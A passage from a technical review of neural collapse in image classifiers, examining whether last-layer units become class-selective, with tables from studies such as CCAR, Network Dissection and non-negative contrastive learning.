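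The trained features were almost three-dimensional. Three principal components reproduced them with a relative error of about 0.2 percent, compared with 61 percent for the raw images. This fits the theorem but shows nothing about individual units, since rotating the features would leave the error unchanged. The weight plots are more relevant because they compare individual units' output weights with the three ideal class directions, and each group's average input weights with the average image of its digit. Min and colleagues report that both match the predicted alignment. This suggests that the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary, although three easily distinguished digits are a very simple test.

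They also replaced the linear classifier of ResNet18 and ResNet50 with a two-layer ReLU network of 1,000 hidden units and trained the modified models on MNIST and CIFAR10. Variation within classes fell greatly when they added RMSNorm before the two-layer network to rescale each feature vector to a standard length. This experiment measured the layer's geometry, so it provides only indirect evidence about single units.

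### Groups of units instead of one unit per class

None of these theorems implies that each class has a single unit. Disjoint supports mean only that no two classes share a unit, and a class can have any number of units to itself. In Min and colleagues' result, the weights g_i within a group can be any non-negative numbers whose squares add up to 1.

Suppose three units in a larger version of the four-class layer respond only to cats. Their activations for a cat could be (1.155, 0, 0), (0.667, 0.667, 0.667) or (0.943, 0.667, 0). All three have a squared length of 4/3, so a squared penalty on the features does not distinguish between them. The loss does not either, if the classifier's weights change to match. Which one training produces could depend on the starting weights, or on something that treats the unit axes differently from other directions, such as dropout or an L1 penalty.

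The groups can also differ in size. One class could occupy a single unit and another 400, and the class means would still form an orthogonal frame as long as their lengths were equal. In a layer of 512 units with ten classes, the weights within the groups have up to 512 − 10 = 502 degrees of freedom, compared with 4,563 for the orientation of an unrestricted simplex ETF. Requiring the class means to be non-negative and orthogonal therefore removes most of the continuous freedom but leaves a substantial amount, along with the choice of which units belong to which class.

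Having one unit per class is a special case of disjoint supports. Hong and Ling analyze a collapsed two-class network that has a separate group of units for each class. When they calculate its error on new data, they simplify the network to one unit per class, because the error of the general case is too complicated to compute exactly.

An investigator can still find many selective neurons in a group of units. Each active unit in the cat group responds to cats and to no other class in the training set, so its selectivity index is 1. But the index does not measure how much of the cat signal the unit carries. If 50 units share the signal equally, each accounts for 2 percent of the squared length of the cats' class mean.

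Wang and colleagues apply the same principle in non-negative contrastive learning, which trains networks without class labels and uses non-negativity to make individual units easier to interpret.

### Measuring angles before centring

The usual NC2 measures cannot show whether a collapsed ReLU layer has disjoint supports, because they subtract the global mean first. All three arrangements in the four-class table get a perfect score. Massion and colleagues prove that centring produces a simplex ETF for a family of frames that includes the orthogonal frame and the simplex ETF itself. The offset Hadamard arrangement is outside this family, but centring it also produces a simplex ETF.

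Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the angles between the class means without centring them. Tirer and Bruna propose taking the matrix of inner products between the uncentred class means, rescaling it, and measuring its distance from the identity matrix rescaled in the same way. This distance is 0 for an orthogonal frame. In the four-class examples, it is 0 for the standard arrangement and 0.77 for the Hadamard arrangement with two classes per unit.

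The measure tests selectivity only if the features are non-negative. It also gives 0 for the perpendicular Hadamard arrangement, which has negative values, because rotation preserves inner products whether or not we centre the class means first.

In Tirer and Bruna's simulations of their extended model with four classes and 20 units, this measure fell towards zero, as their theorem predicts. For their ResNet18 networks trained on MNIST, they reported how close the centred features were to a simplex ETF. Those results confirm neural collapse but do not show whether the units had disjoint supports.

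Dang and colleagues provide more direct evidence from trained networks. They trained a six-layer fully connected network, VGG11 and ResNet18 on imbalanced subsets of MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, and used uncentred inner products to measure how far the class means were from the perpendicular arrangement their theorem predicts. The discrepancy became small during training. Since the ReLU features were non-negative, this implies that different classes shared little activation. However, the experiments were designed to match the theory, with an explicit penalty on the features and a default of 4,000 epochs, so they do not show that ordinary training has the same effect.

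A small average cosine is also weaker evidence when there are many classes. If every unit responds equally to s of the K classes and to no others, and the class means have equal lengths, the average cosine between class means is (s−1)/(K−1). For ten classes with two per unit, this is 0.11, which is easy to detect. For 1,000 classes with five per unit, it is only 0.004.

The largest cosines are more informative in this case because they reveal shared units that an average over all pairs would hide. Suppose a layer has 2,048 units and each serves five of the 1,000 classes. Each class then has about ten units. If no two classes share more than one unit, each class shares a unit with about 40 others. The cosine is about 0.1 for those pairs and zero for the rest.

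A unit can be active for more than one class even when the cosine for every pair of classes is small. With ten classes and about 51 units per class, adding a weak activation to every unit for every class raises the cosines to 0.05 when the added activation is about 2 percent of a unit's activation for its own class. Each unit's selectivity index is then still above 0.95, but its class consistency has dropped from 1 to 0.1.

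## Experiments that choose the orientation of the class means

If the orientation of a simplex ETF does not affect the loss, researchers should be able to choose it by hand without losing accuracy. The choice would still determine what individual units respond to. Some experiments fix the classifier before training, and others change the loss so that particular units respond to particular classes.

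### Fixing the classifier before training

Zhu and colleagues set the classifier's weights to a simplex ETF and trained only the earlier layers. They also cut the last layer to one unit per class. On ResNet18, these two changes reduced memory use by more than 20 percent, and accuracy was on par with ordinary training.

Their orientation gives each class its own unit. With the standard matrix as the classifier, the score of class k is proportional to

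h_k − (h_1 + … + h_K)/K

Because the subtracted average is the same for every class, the network predicts "cat" exactly when the cat unit is the most active of the K units, apart from the effect of any biases. The cat unit might still respond a little to dogs, but if training reaches full collapse, the centred class means line up with the classifier's rows and the layer has the standard orientation.

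Markou, Ajanthan and Gould (2024), in *Guiding Neural Collapse*, compared a fixed classifier with a learned one on several networks. Their fixed classifier also used the standard matrix, but they kept the layer at its usual width, so the classifier has zero weights on all but the first K units. They also scaled every feature vector to the same length, so activity in the remaining units only weakens the class scores. For CIFAR10, this pushes the network to use ten units and set the rest to zero.

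In a third version, they moved the classifier during training to the simplex ETF nearest the current class means. The table gives the median test accuracy, in percent, of five runs after 200 epochs.

| Dataset and network | Learned classifier | Fixed, one unit per class | Nearest simplex ETF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet18 | 84.0 | 84.5 | 84.8 |
| CIFAR10, VGG13 | 90.3 | 72.5 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR100, ResNet50 | 51.3 | 48.0 | 50.5 |
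| CIFAR100, VGG13 | 67.5 | 62.8 | 67.1 |
| STL10, ResNet50 | 63.6 | 64.3 | 62.8 |
| STL10, VGG13 | 81.6 | 79.5 | 79.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 60.0 | 61.5 | 65.4 |

The fixed classifier did slightly better than the learned one in three cases and worse in four. The only large drop was on CIFAR10 with VGG13, where test accuracy ranged from 56.9 to 90.5 percent across the five runs. The best run matched ordinary training, so this network can learn the fixed orientation.

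The training accuracies suggest that the other runs failed to learn whole classes. The lowest was 59.6 percent, the median 79.4 and the highest 99.1. Each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR10, so these are close to the accuracies of networks that miss four classes, two classes and none. This could happen if a ReLU comes before the ten units and some of them output zero for every training image. A ReLU unit that always outputs zero gets no gradient, and no other unit can represent the class that depends on it. In a random orientation, every class would depend on many units, so losing one would matter much less. Markou and colleagues do not test this explanation.

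They did train ResNet18 on CIFAR10 with a fixed classifier in a random orientation, which gives the most direct comparison of two orientations in these experiments. They show results only for this network, as training curves without a table of accuracies.

Markou and colleagues ran the simplified model with free features on 10 to 1,000 classes, and all three versions ended with identical accuracy. No earlier layers limit the features in this model, so the result supports the theory that the final loss is the same for every orientation. The weaker results in real networks come from something the model omits.

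### Moving the target to the nearest orientation

A fixed classifier can still slow training down, because the features have to turn towards it. To avoid this, Markou and colleagues choose U at each step to minimise

‖H − UM‖² + (δ/2) ‖U − U_previous‖²

Here H contains the current centred class means and M is the standard simplex ETF, both scaled to a Frobenius norm of 1. Without the second term, the minimum would be the squared Procrustes distance between the class means and a perfect simplex ETF. The second term, with δ = 0.001, keeps the target from changing abruptly when several choices of U fit equally well. A very large δ would fix U and reduce the method to a fixed classifier.

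The nearest target gave the highest median training accuracy at epoch 50 in all seven cases. On ImageNet it reached 74.1 percent, compared with 70.4 for the fixed classifier and 58.4 for the learned one. The final gap on ImageNet also seems to come mostly from faster training. Markou and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a learned classifier, trained with the same optimizer, reached 65.5 percent test accuracy at epoch 350, while their own method peaked at about epoch 80.

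So the distance between the target and the current features matters during training, even if every orientation is equally good at the end. In *Neural Collapse Terminus*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument about networks that learn new classes in stages. They reserve one simplex ETF for all the classes that will ever arrive, but argue that imposing it at once would cause a large loss on the new classes and shift the features sharply, making the network forget old classes. They therefore start each class's classifier weights near its current mean and move them gradually to their final position.

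Earlier methods benefited less from choosing the orientation. According to Markou and colleagues, a 2022 method for imbalanced data fixed the classifier in an arbitrary orientation and relied on the network to adapt, with no gain in speed. A 2023 method let the network learn a rotation of the target, which raised test accuracy only minimally.

Later work by Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), *Neural Collapse by Design*, suggests that much of the delay comes from the lengths of the vectors, not the orientation of the class means. Cross-entropy keeps falling if features and weights grow longer, even when their angles don't improve. Koromilas and colleagues therefore scale every feature vector and classifier row to length 1. One of their two new losses also compares each row with all the examples in a batch, which gives the row many more wrong matches to move away from.

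On four benchmarks, including ImageNet, their losses beat the accuracy of cross-entropy and came close to full collapse. They matched cross-entropy's final values on four of five collapse measures in under 7.5 percent of the training steps. These losses depend only on inner products between features and classifier rows, so rotating both together changes nothing. A network can therefore collapse quickly without anyone choosing an orientation for it. (This does not explain away the advantage of the nearest target, because Markou and colleagues normalised features and weights in all three versions.)

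### Contrastive learning with non-negative features

Contrastive learning offers a more direct test of what happens to single units. It trains a network without labels to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image and dissimilar features for different images. Wang and colleagues prove that if a contrastive loss depends only on inner products between features, any rotation of an optimal solution is also optimal, because rotation preserves those inner products.

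They then add a ReLU to the network's output and leave the rest of the method alone. Under three assumptions, they prove that the best solution is unique except for the order of the units:

- Images belong to hidden classes, and the two copies of an image are independent draws from the same hidden class.
- Every hidden class has at least one image that belongs to no other.
- The layer has exactly as many units as there are hidden classes.

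Any other best solution has the same inner products as the known one, so some rotation T turns the known solution into it. An image that belongs only to hidden class c activates only unit c in the known solution, so its features in the other solution are a positive multiple of row c of T. Features must be non-negative, so row c has no negative entries, and the same argument applies to every other row. A rotation matrix without negative entries can only reorder the units.

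The solution is unique only under the assumption about the number of units. With extra units, a class could spread over a group of them, as with disjoint supports in classifiers.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with ResNet18 networks. For a typical image, about 90 percent of the outputs were zero with the ReLU, and almost none were zero without it. Their plots also show higher class consistency with the ReLU. Both comparisons overstate the ReLU's advantage, though, because both measures count any nonzero output as active, and outputs without the ReLU are almost never exactly zero.

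The same problem affects the comparison with an L1 penalty on the outputs. On CIFAR10, with a different contrastive loss, 69.7 percent of the outputs were exactly zero with the ReLU and 0.03 percent with the penalty. Gradient steps can bring an output very close to zero without making it exactly zero.

A better test is to remove most of the units. Wang and colleagues kept 512 of 2,048 outputs, chosen either at random or by highest average activation, and trained a linear classifier on them. They also used the outputs to retrieve images of the same class and scored the ten closest matches. The results are for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

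| Outputs kept | Ordinary: accuracy | Non-negative: accuracy | Ordinary: retrieval | Non-negative: retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 | 66.8 | 68.9 | 10.9 | 14.2 |
| 512 at random | 66.2 | 64.3 | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| 512 most active | 66.5 | 68.9 | 10.2 | 14.2 |

In the ordinary network, any quarter of the units is about as good as any other, as expected if the information is spread over all of them. In the non-negative network, the most active quarter is enough on its own, while keeping only a random quarter hurts performance a lot. The unit axes clearly matter there, but this only shows that some units are more useful than others. A useful unit could still respond to several classes.

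The experiment that comes closest to counting units per class used CIFAR10 labels to decide which images belonged together. With the ReLU, most of the activation fell on ten units, matching the number of classes. Without it, the average activation differed little from unit to unit. Disjoint supports with one unit per class would produce ten active units, but average activation alone cannot confirm that each unit responds to a different class.

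The non-negative version did not lose accuracy. A linear classifier trained on its frozen features scored 87.8 percent on CIFAR10, against 87.6 for the ordinary version, and 59.7 against 58.6 on CIFAR100. As is usual in contrastive learning, these features come from a layer before the ReLU. The ImageNet-100 results in the table are more relevant because they use the non-negative outputs themselves.

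One practical drawback was that 86 of 512 units in one network were silent for every image. Wang and colleagues fixed this by letting silent units receive a small gradient. This change helped on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 but did worse than a plain ReLU on ImageNet-100.

They also tried non-negativity in ordinary supervised training, by applying a ReLU to both the features and the classifier's weights. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose from 76.1 to 78.6 percent for a ResNet18 trained from scratch. The gain more likely comes from how training proceeds than from where the classes end up, including any better alignment with units. A standard ResNet18 already has non-negative features, and non-negative weights do not restrict its predictions. Adding the same sufficiently large vector to every row of W makes all the weights non-negative, and it shifts all the class scores equally, so the predictions stay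 the same.

### Giving each class a block of units

Samanta and colleagues assign classes to units explicitly. Their method, Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR), divides the last layer into equal blocks, one per class. A ResNet18 has 512 units, so with 100 classes each block has five, and the 12 left over belong to no class. For an image of class y, the training loss is

cross-entropy + λ × (average of h_j² over all units j outside the block of class y)

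with λ = 3. If the penalty reached zero, every class would be active only in its own block. The class means would then have disjoint supports, even in a layer without a ReLU.

The penalty does not constrain the arrangement inside a block, because rotating the five cat units among themselves changes neither the sum of squares inside the block nor the sum outside it. Samanta and colleagues want this freedom so that different units in a block can respond to different features of the same class, such as the front and side of a vehicle.

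This structure is compatible with neural collapse, although they present it as an alternative. They say neural collapse "typically leads to a Simplex geometry where all dimensions are coupled". If the class means in separate blocks have equal lengths, centring them gives an exact simplex ETF. CCAR rules out most orientations of that simplex.

In practice, many units outside each block stayed active. The share of units at zero for a typical image rose from 11 to 58 percent on CIFAR100, and from under 2 to 28 percent on ImageNet-100. With perfect blocks it would be 99 percent, since only five of the 512 units should be active. On ImageNet-100, about 370 units were still active for an average image, most of them presumably at low values. A squared penalty leaves small activations like these because its gradient shrinks as an activation approaches zero.

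Class consistency was also higher with CCAR, but the paper defines it in two ways. One is the measure that Wang and colleagues use. The other counts how many of the ten images that activate a unit most belong to the class assigned to the unit's block. A network trained with plain cross-entropy would score badly under the second definition even if it had units that responded only to cats, because its training doesn't assign classes to blocks of units.

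CCAR did not reduce accuracy on clean data. Linear classifiers trained on the frozen features scored 75.7 percent on CIFAR100, compared with 74.5 for plain cross-entropy, and 80.6 against 77.6 on ImageNet-100. (A separate comparison in the same paper has a smaller gap, 78.2 against 77.4.)

Together with the results of Zhu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, this is good evidence that networks can align classes with units while losing little or no accuracy. If another network trained on a similar task has no class-selective units, the task did not require their absence. The failed VGG13 runs call for some caution, since networks may be harder to train when each class is aligned with a single unit than when it is aligned with a block of five or a group determined during training.

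### Whether alignment explains the robustness

Samanta and colleagues are mainly interested in robustness. With 90 percent of the labels replaced at random, CCAR still reached 74.2 percent on CIFAR100, while plain cross-entropy fell to 52.7 percent. They attribute the difference to the separate blocks. The paper does not make clear whether the wrong labels affected the whole network or only the linear classifier trained on top. In one description of the method, the network is trained before the noise is introduced, which would make such a high score much less surprising.

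Their own comparisons also suggest that the unit axes contribute little to the result. All rows below are for CIFAR100. Center loss pulls each image's features towards a learned centre for its class, the cosine margin compares angles to the class means, and the class subspaces come from feature statistics.

| Added to cross-entropy | Assigns classes to units in advance? | Clean labels | 90% noise |
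|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | 74.5 | 52.7 |
| Center loss | no | 75.4 | 69.7 |
| Contrastive loss | no | 75.7 | 72.3 |
| Non-negative contrastive loss | no | 74.2 | 67.3 |
| Cosine margin | no | 74.7 | 72.8 |
| Penalty outside estimated class subspaces | no | 75.7 | 72.9 |
| Penalty outside blocks, absolute values | yes | 73.1 | 69.1 |
| Penalty outside blocks, squares (CCAR) | yes | 75.7 | 74.2 |

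At 90 percent noise, keeping each class in a subspace estimated from the data gains 20.2 points, compared with 21.5 for CCAR. Using CCAR's blocks with absolute values instead of squares does better than plain cross-entropy and the non-negative contrastive loss, but worse than the other four methods that don't assign blocks. On ImageNet-100 at the same noise level, adding a contrastive loss gives 79.5 percent and CCAR gives 80.0 percent.

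Besides changing the orientation of the class means, the penalty pulls examples of a class closer together. This is because its average for a class is the squared length of the class mean outside the block plus the variance of the features there. On CIFAR100, the ratio of between-class to within-class scatter was 2.44 with CCAR and 0.77 without. A rotation cannot change this ratio, so the networks differ in their geometry as well as in what their units respond to. Tighter, better-separated classes are an obvious reason for a linear classifier to be less affected by wrong labels.

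The theory in the paper has the same limitation. Samanta and colleagues prove that a disturbance δ to the features cannot change the network's answer from class y if its length is below

the smallest value of (w_y · h)/‖w_y − w_k‖ over the other classes k

This bound depends only on an inner product and a length, so it is the same for every rotated copy of the network. It supports keeping classes in perpendicular subspaces, but those subspaces could lie in any direction. On perturbed images, CCAR did better than cross-entropy against random noise and a simple one-step attack, and about the same against a stronger 20-step attack.

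Applying the CCAR penalty to Rh instead of h, where R is a fixed random rotation, could isolate the effect of orientation. The network would then have to keep each class in a block of rotated axes, and its individual units would look no more selective than arbitrary directions. If the last layer is linear and training uses gradient descent, accuracy and robustness would be the same as with ordinary blocks, given suitably rotated starting weights, because the loss is symmetric under rotation. In a network with a ReLU before the classifier, such as ResNet18, the rotated blocks might be harder to learn, and the effect on accuracy and robustness would have to be measured experimentally.

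## What single units do in trained classifiers

A fixed classifier, an added ReLU or an extra penalty can influence what each unit responds to, but most classifiers are trained without these. Few researchers have measured single units in ordinary networks that had clearly collapsed. The most detailed figures come from Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, who came across them while studying how the activations of different units correlate.

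### Silent units in collapsed networks

The experiments used fully connected networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 ReLU units, trained on four image datasets with squared-error loss and stochastic gradient descent. Training ran for 300 epochs and was repeated from ten random starts per dataset. The correlation between every pair of units in a layer was then computed separately for each class. This correlation is undefined for a unit that outputs zero for every image of the class, because its output is constant. The last layer had so many of these units that they distorted the results.

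Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto call such a unit dead for that class, but "silent" is a better word because most of these units are active for other classes. The table gives averages over the ten starts, measured on training images. The first three "silent" columns show the share of last-layer units that are silent for an average class. The terminal phase is the training that continues after a network stops making errors on its training examples.

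| Dataset | Final NC1 | Final NC2 | Silent at the start | Silent before the terminal phase | Silent at the end | Silent for some classes, active for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.004 | 0.27 | 19% | 14% | 26% | 60% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.002 | 0.19 | 21% | 10% | 29% | 79% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.034 | 0.19 | 14% | 3% | 24% | 51% |
| CIFAR100 | 0.001 | 0.19 | 20% | 6% | 56% | 99.98% |

These networks came close to collapse. NC1 started between 1.25 and 48. By the end, the nearest-mean rule and the network gave different labels on fewer than one training image in a thousand. NC2 is the distance between the rescaled table of inner products and that of a perfect simplex ETF. It fell to between a seventh and two fifths of its starting value, so the class means were still noticeably different from a perfect ETF.

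The last column is easy to misread in the paper itself. The text puts the share of units that are silent for only some classes at 51 to 79 percent, but this range leaves out CIFAR100, where the table lists 4,095 of the 4,096 units. The abstract's range of 24 to 56 percent is instead the share of units that are silent for an average class. The CIFAR100 figure is also less impressive than it looks, because a unit counts if it is silent for just one class, and with 100 classes it has many more chances to qualify.

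### How many classes a unit serves

If the class means had disjoint supports, as theorems about non-negative features predict, each unit would be active for at most one class. With K classes, an average class would then activate at most 1/K of the units, so at least 90 percent would be silent on the ten-class datasets and at least 99 percent on CIFAR100. The measured shares of silent units are 24 to 29 percent on the ten-class datasets and 56 percent on CIFAR100.

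A layer could also have no silent units if every unit had a large enough offset. In a randomly oriented frame with the smallest offsets that avoid negative values, each unit is silent for exactly one class, so on average 10 percent of units are silent for a given class when there are ten classes, and 1 percent when there are 100. In the trained networks, an average unit is active for about seven of ten classes, or 44 of 100, which places these networks between a fully selective layer and a fully distributed one.

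That average combines a large group of units that respond to nearly every class with a smaller group that respond to about four of the ten classes on average. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto also counted the units that are silent for fewer than a fifth of the classes, which on a ten-class dataset means one class or none. There were 2,577 of them on MNIST, 2,232 on FashionMNIST and 2,624 on CIFAR10, or 54 to 64 percent of the layer. The average for the remaining units works out at between 5.3 and 6.4 silent classes each, depending on the dataset and on how many units are silent for every class.

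On CIFAR100, only 161 units were silent for fewer than 20 classes. The others were active for about 42 classes on average.

These counts also limit how many units can respond to only one class. On MNIST, an average of 1,058 units are silent for each class, which makes 10,580 pairs of a class and a silent unit across the ten classes. A unit that responds to only one class accounts for nine of these pairs, so there can be at most 1,175 such units. Some of the pairs are already known to belong to other units, which lowers the limit to 945, or 23 percent of the layer. The same calculation gives limits of 24 percent for FashionMNIST, 22 percent for CIFAR10 and 46 percent for CIFAR100.

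There is no matching lower limit, because if the inactivity is spread fairly evenly over the less active units, no unit in any of these layers responds to just one class. Counting how many classes each unit responds to would show whether any do.

### What silence misses

Silence is a strict test because a unit fails it if even one image produces a tiny activation. Like class consistency, it ignores how strong the activations are, so the layers might contain many units with a selectivity index close to 1 that the counts do not reveal. But a unit that is silent for cats and equally active for the other nine classes counts as silent for some classes, even though no single class activates it most.

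Angles between the uncentred class means would help here, but the NC2 values come from centred ones.

Before any training, between 14 and 21 percent of the units were silent for an average class, presumably because their random weights gave the ReLU a negative input for every image of that class. On CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, most of the units that were silent at the end of training became silent later. An average CIFAR10 class had 124 silent units before the terminal phase and 998 at the end, so at least 874 of the 998 became silent in between. On CIFAR100, at least 2,051 of 2,278 did. The result for MNIST is less clear, because up to 570 of its 1,058 silent units could already have been silent before the terminal phase.

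The timing fits the idea that collapse pushes the class means of a ReLU layer apart until they share fewer units. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto mention this explanation but stress that their results are correlational. Units can also die for reasons unrelated to collapse, for example when a large update leaves a unit's input negative for whole classes. The experiments used only one loss, one activation function and one very weak weight decay setting. That weak penalty might also be why the networks stopped so far short of disjoint supports, since the theorems rely on a penalty to make perpendicular class means the best solution.

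Their networks were also fully connected. In a ResNet, each last-layer feature is an average over positions in the image, so it is zero only if the unit is off at every position. Exact zeros are probably rarer in ResNets than in fully connected networks, even if the units are equally selective by other measures.

The authors suggest repeating the study with activation functions such as leaky ReLU or GELU, which almost never output exactly zero. This would avoid undefined correlations, but a unit's silence would no longer be a useful measure of its selectivity. A comparison with randomly rotated axes would work for any activation function.

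### Patterns of active units

Even when each unit is on for several classes, the pattern of on and off units can identify a class. In the offset Hadamard arrangement, for example, only cats turn on all three active units. A code like this depends on the unit axes, because a rotation can change which units are on.

*The Sign Code* tests whether the signs of trained networks' last-layer features are enough to classify images. The method records each activation as +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative or zero, ignoring how strongly the unit responds. It then classifies a new image by majority vote among the training images whose signs differ from its own in the fewest places.

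The experiments used 540 trained models, covering feedforward networks, ResNet18 and vision transformers, four activation functions and three datasets. In all these combinations, the accuracy from signs alone was close to that of the full network. Small networks did worse, but in a separate series of networks the gap fell below 3 percentage points once the networks were deep and wide enough.

The vote uses every sign in the layer, so high accuracy does not require any selective units. The class can probably be read in a similar way from the collapsed networks of Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto. On MNIST, these networks have 2,446 units that are silent for some classes and active for others, and two digits are unlikely to have the same pattern across all of them.

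The networks in *The Sign Code*, however, had not collapsed. The feedforward networks trained on house numbers had large scatter within classes, and the nearest-mean rule reached 60 to 70 percent test accuracy at best, while the networks themselves reached about 80 percent. The paper's results therefore show that class information can be present in signs well before collapse, but not how a collapsed frame is oriented relative to the units.

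It is also unclear how much the result depends on the unit axes. If you project two vectors onto a random direction, the probability that the projections have opposite signs is the angle between the vectors divided by 180 degrees. The signs along 1,024 random directions are enough to estimate that angle to within about 3 degrees. Images with similar features would therefore still have similar signs after a random rotation, and the vote would probably still work.

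### Flipping signs inside the network

Another experiment reversed the signs of randomly chosen units' activations in every hidden layer during a forward pass, without changing their sizes. Reversing 20 percent of the signs reduced accuracy to about 10 percent, which is chance for ten classes. This happened with all four activation functions, in both feedforward networks and ResNet18.

The opposite test replaced the size of every activation with a random number and kept the original signs. ResNet18 still classified 93 to 95 percent of the images correctly. The feedforward networks lost about 2 percentage points with tanh and 32 to 36 points with the other three activation functions.

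The contrast is striking but somewhat unfair, because errors could build up from layer to layer in the first test but not in the second, where the researchers restored the correct signs at every layer. They acknowledge this asymmetry and explain that they needed it to separate the two effects.

Reversing 20 percent of the signs is also a large disturbance. On average, the cosine between the original and altered activation vectors is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the vector turns by about 53 degrees in every hidden layer. In a ReLU network, reversing the sign of an active unit also gives later layers a negative value, which they never received in training because a ReLU cannot produce one. Silent units are unaffected because their output is zero.

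Reversing 20 percent of the coordinates along any set of perpendicular axes, including randomly rotated ones, would also turn the vector by about 53 degrees. If accuracy fell just as far with the random axes, the test would show only that networks do not tolerate large disturbances. If it fell less, the unit axes themselves would matter.

A third experiment links the sign patterns to generalisation. The researchers penalised networks when images of the same class activated the same units. With the SiLU activation function, training accuracy still reached 97 percent, but test accuracy dropped to about 40 percent. Networks seem to do better on new images when images of the same class share a sign pattern, although the penalty may have changed other properties of the features.

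### Units compared with random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested whether single units are special in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), before the term "neural collapse" existed. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST and in AlexNet, they compared the images that activated a unit most strongly with the images whose activations lay furthest along a random direction. The images in each set shared visible features, such as a round stroke in the same place, whether the set came from a unit or a random direction. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that there was "no distinction" between the two, and that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole.

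They judged the images only by eye. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) repeated the comparison with a numerical measure and got the opposite result.

Their method needs images in which people have marked where each thing is. They assembled a collection with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. They then tested each unit in three steps:

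1. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all image positions.
2. Mark the regions of each image where the unit is above that level.
3. For each concept, divide the area where the unit's regions and the labelled regions overlap by the total area that either of them covers.

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if this ratio is above 0.04. The threshold is lenient, since a detector can miss most of the labelled area or respond in many other places. Bau and colleagues scored a layer by counting the different concepts for which it had a detector.

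They applied this to the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet that had learned to recognise 205 kinds of places, such as kitchens and coasts. After a random rotation of the layer, the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The threshold was equally lenient before and after the rotation, so its leniency cannot explain the drop.

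The rotation did not affect accuracy, but this was guaranteed because the next layer can undo it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) ran a more informative test in an expanded version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet, rotated their output, and retrained the remaining layers from scratch. The network reached 51.7 percent accuracy, compared with 51.9 percent when they retrained without a rotation.

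*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, by contrast, found that retraining could not make up for a rotation, because the rotation was applied at a different point in the network. Zhou and colleagues rotated the features after the ReLU and just before a layer that starts with a weighted sum, whose weights can cancel any rotation. In the other study, the rotated values went straight into an activation function, which can destroy information that later layers need.

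### Why the two comparisons disagree

The main reason is probably how each group judged a direction. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the images with the highest values. If images of the same class lie close together in activation space, the images furthest along almost any direction will come from one class or a few similar ones, so they will look related even if the direction is arbitrary. Several of the paper's MNIST examples, for both units and random directions, consist mostly of a single digit.

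Bau and colleagues scored each direction on the whole image collection, so its score also fell wherever it missed a concept or responded to something else. An example from Zhou and colleagues supports this explanation. The top images for the rotated layer's best head detector looked highly consistent, but it scored lower over the full collection than the best single unit. Gale and colleagues found a similar problem with their butterfly unit, whose top images made it look like a much better detector than its full set of responses did.

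The rotated axes also mix signals that were originally separate, because each random axis is a weighted sum of all 256 units. If some units respond to lamps and others to grass or brick, an axis's highest values will come from a mixture of all three, and no single concept will match them well. If the original units had already been arbitrary mixtures, another rotation would have made little difference.

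This is strong evidence that the unit axes were special in that layer, but it does not show that a collapsed last layer has class-selective units. AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer is followed by three more layers, and its units respond to parts and textures that occur in many classes. A collapsed last layer has lost nearly all of this detail.

Training conditions also changed how many detectors appeared. Zhou and colleagues found far fewer in an AlexNet with batch normalization, although its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5 percent against 50.0). Morcos and colleagues likewise measured lower selectivity with batch normalization. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalization makes it easier to rotate features during training, but they did not test this. Without dropout, the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

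### Whether different networks share the same axes

In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) compared four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet with copies trained from different starting weights. For each layer, they recorded every unit's activation at the centre of the image and paired the two networks' units to give the highest correlation. They then repeated the matching after randomly rotating one network's responses. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the convolutional layers, so the original and rotated scores in a row may come from different layers.

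| Network | Lowest score, original | Lowest score, rotated | Highest score, original | Highest score, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.202 | 0.154 | 0.721 | 0.581 |
| ResNet50 | 0.225 | 0.143 | 0.791 | 0.739 |
| VGG16 | 0.288 | 0.181 | 0.746 | 0.599 |
| VGG19 | 0.292 | 0.171 | 0.799 | 0.562 |

The rotation lowered the scores in almost all layers, so independently trained networks favour some of the same axes. But much of the match remained, as it did in the language models that de Varda and colleagues studied.

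Kapoor and colleagues also found that trained networks matched better than untrained ones. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* reports the opposite for all but the narrowest networks on CIFAR10. The two studies used different data, networks and ways of measuring the activations, and any of these could explain the conflicting results.

The CIFAR10 study also helps to explain where shared axes come from. When the researchers copied the first two blocks of one network into another and froze them, the units in the later layers matched much better than those of two separately trained networks. This suggests that the axes of early layers influence those of later ones. Two networks could therefore end up with different last-layer axes because of small differences near the input, even if both have strongly preferred axes.

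Much of this structure seems to arise long before neural collapse. According to Kapoor and colleagues, nearly all of the similarity between trained networks was in place after the first pass through the training data. The object detectors that Zhou and colleagues tracked began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, roughly one pass through their data. In Papyan and colleagues' networks, collapse continued over hundreds of passes. So if a collapsed network has selective units, their preference for a class could have formed before the collapse.

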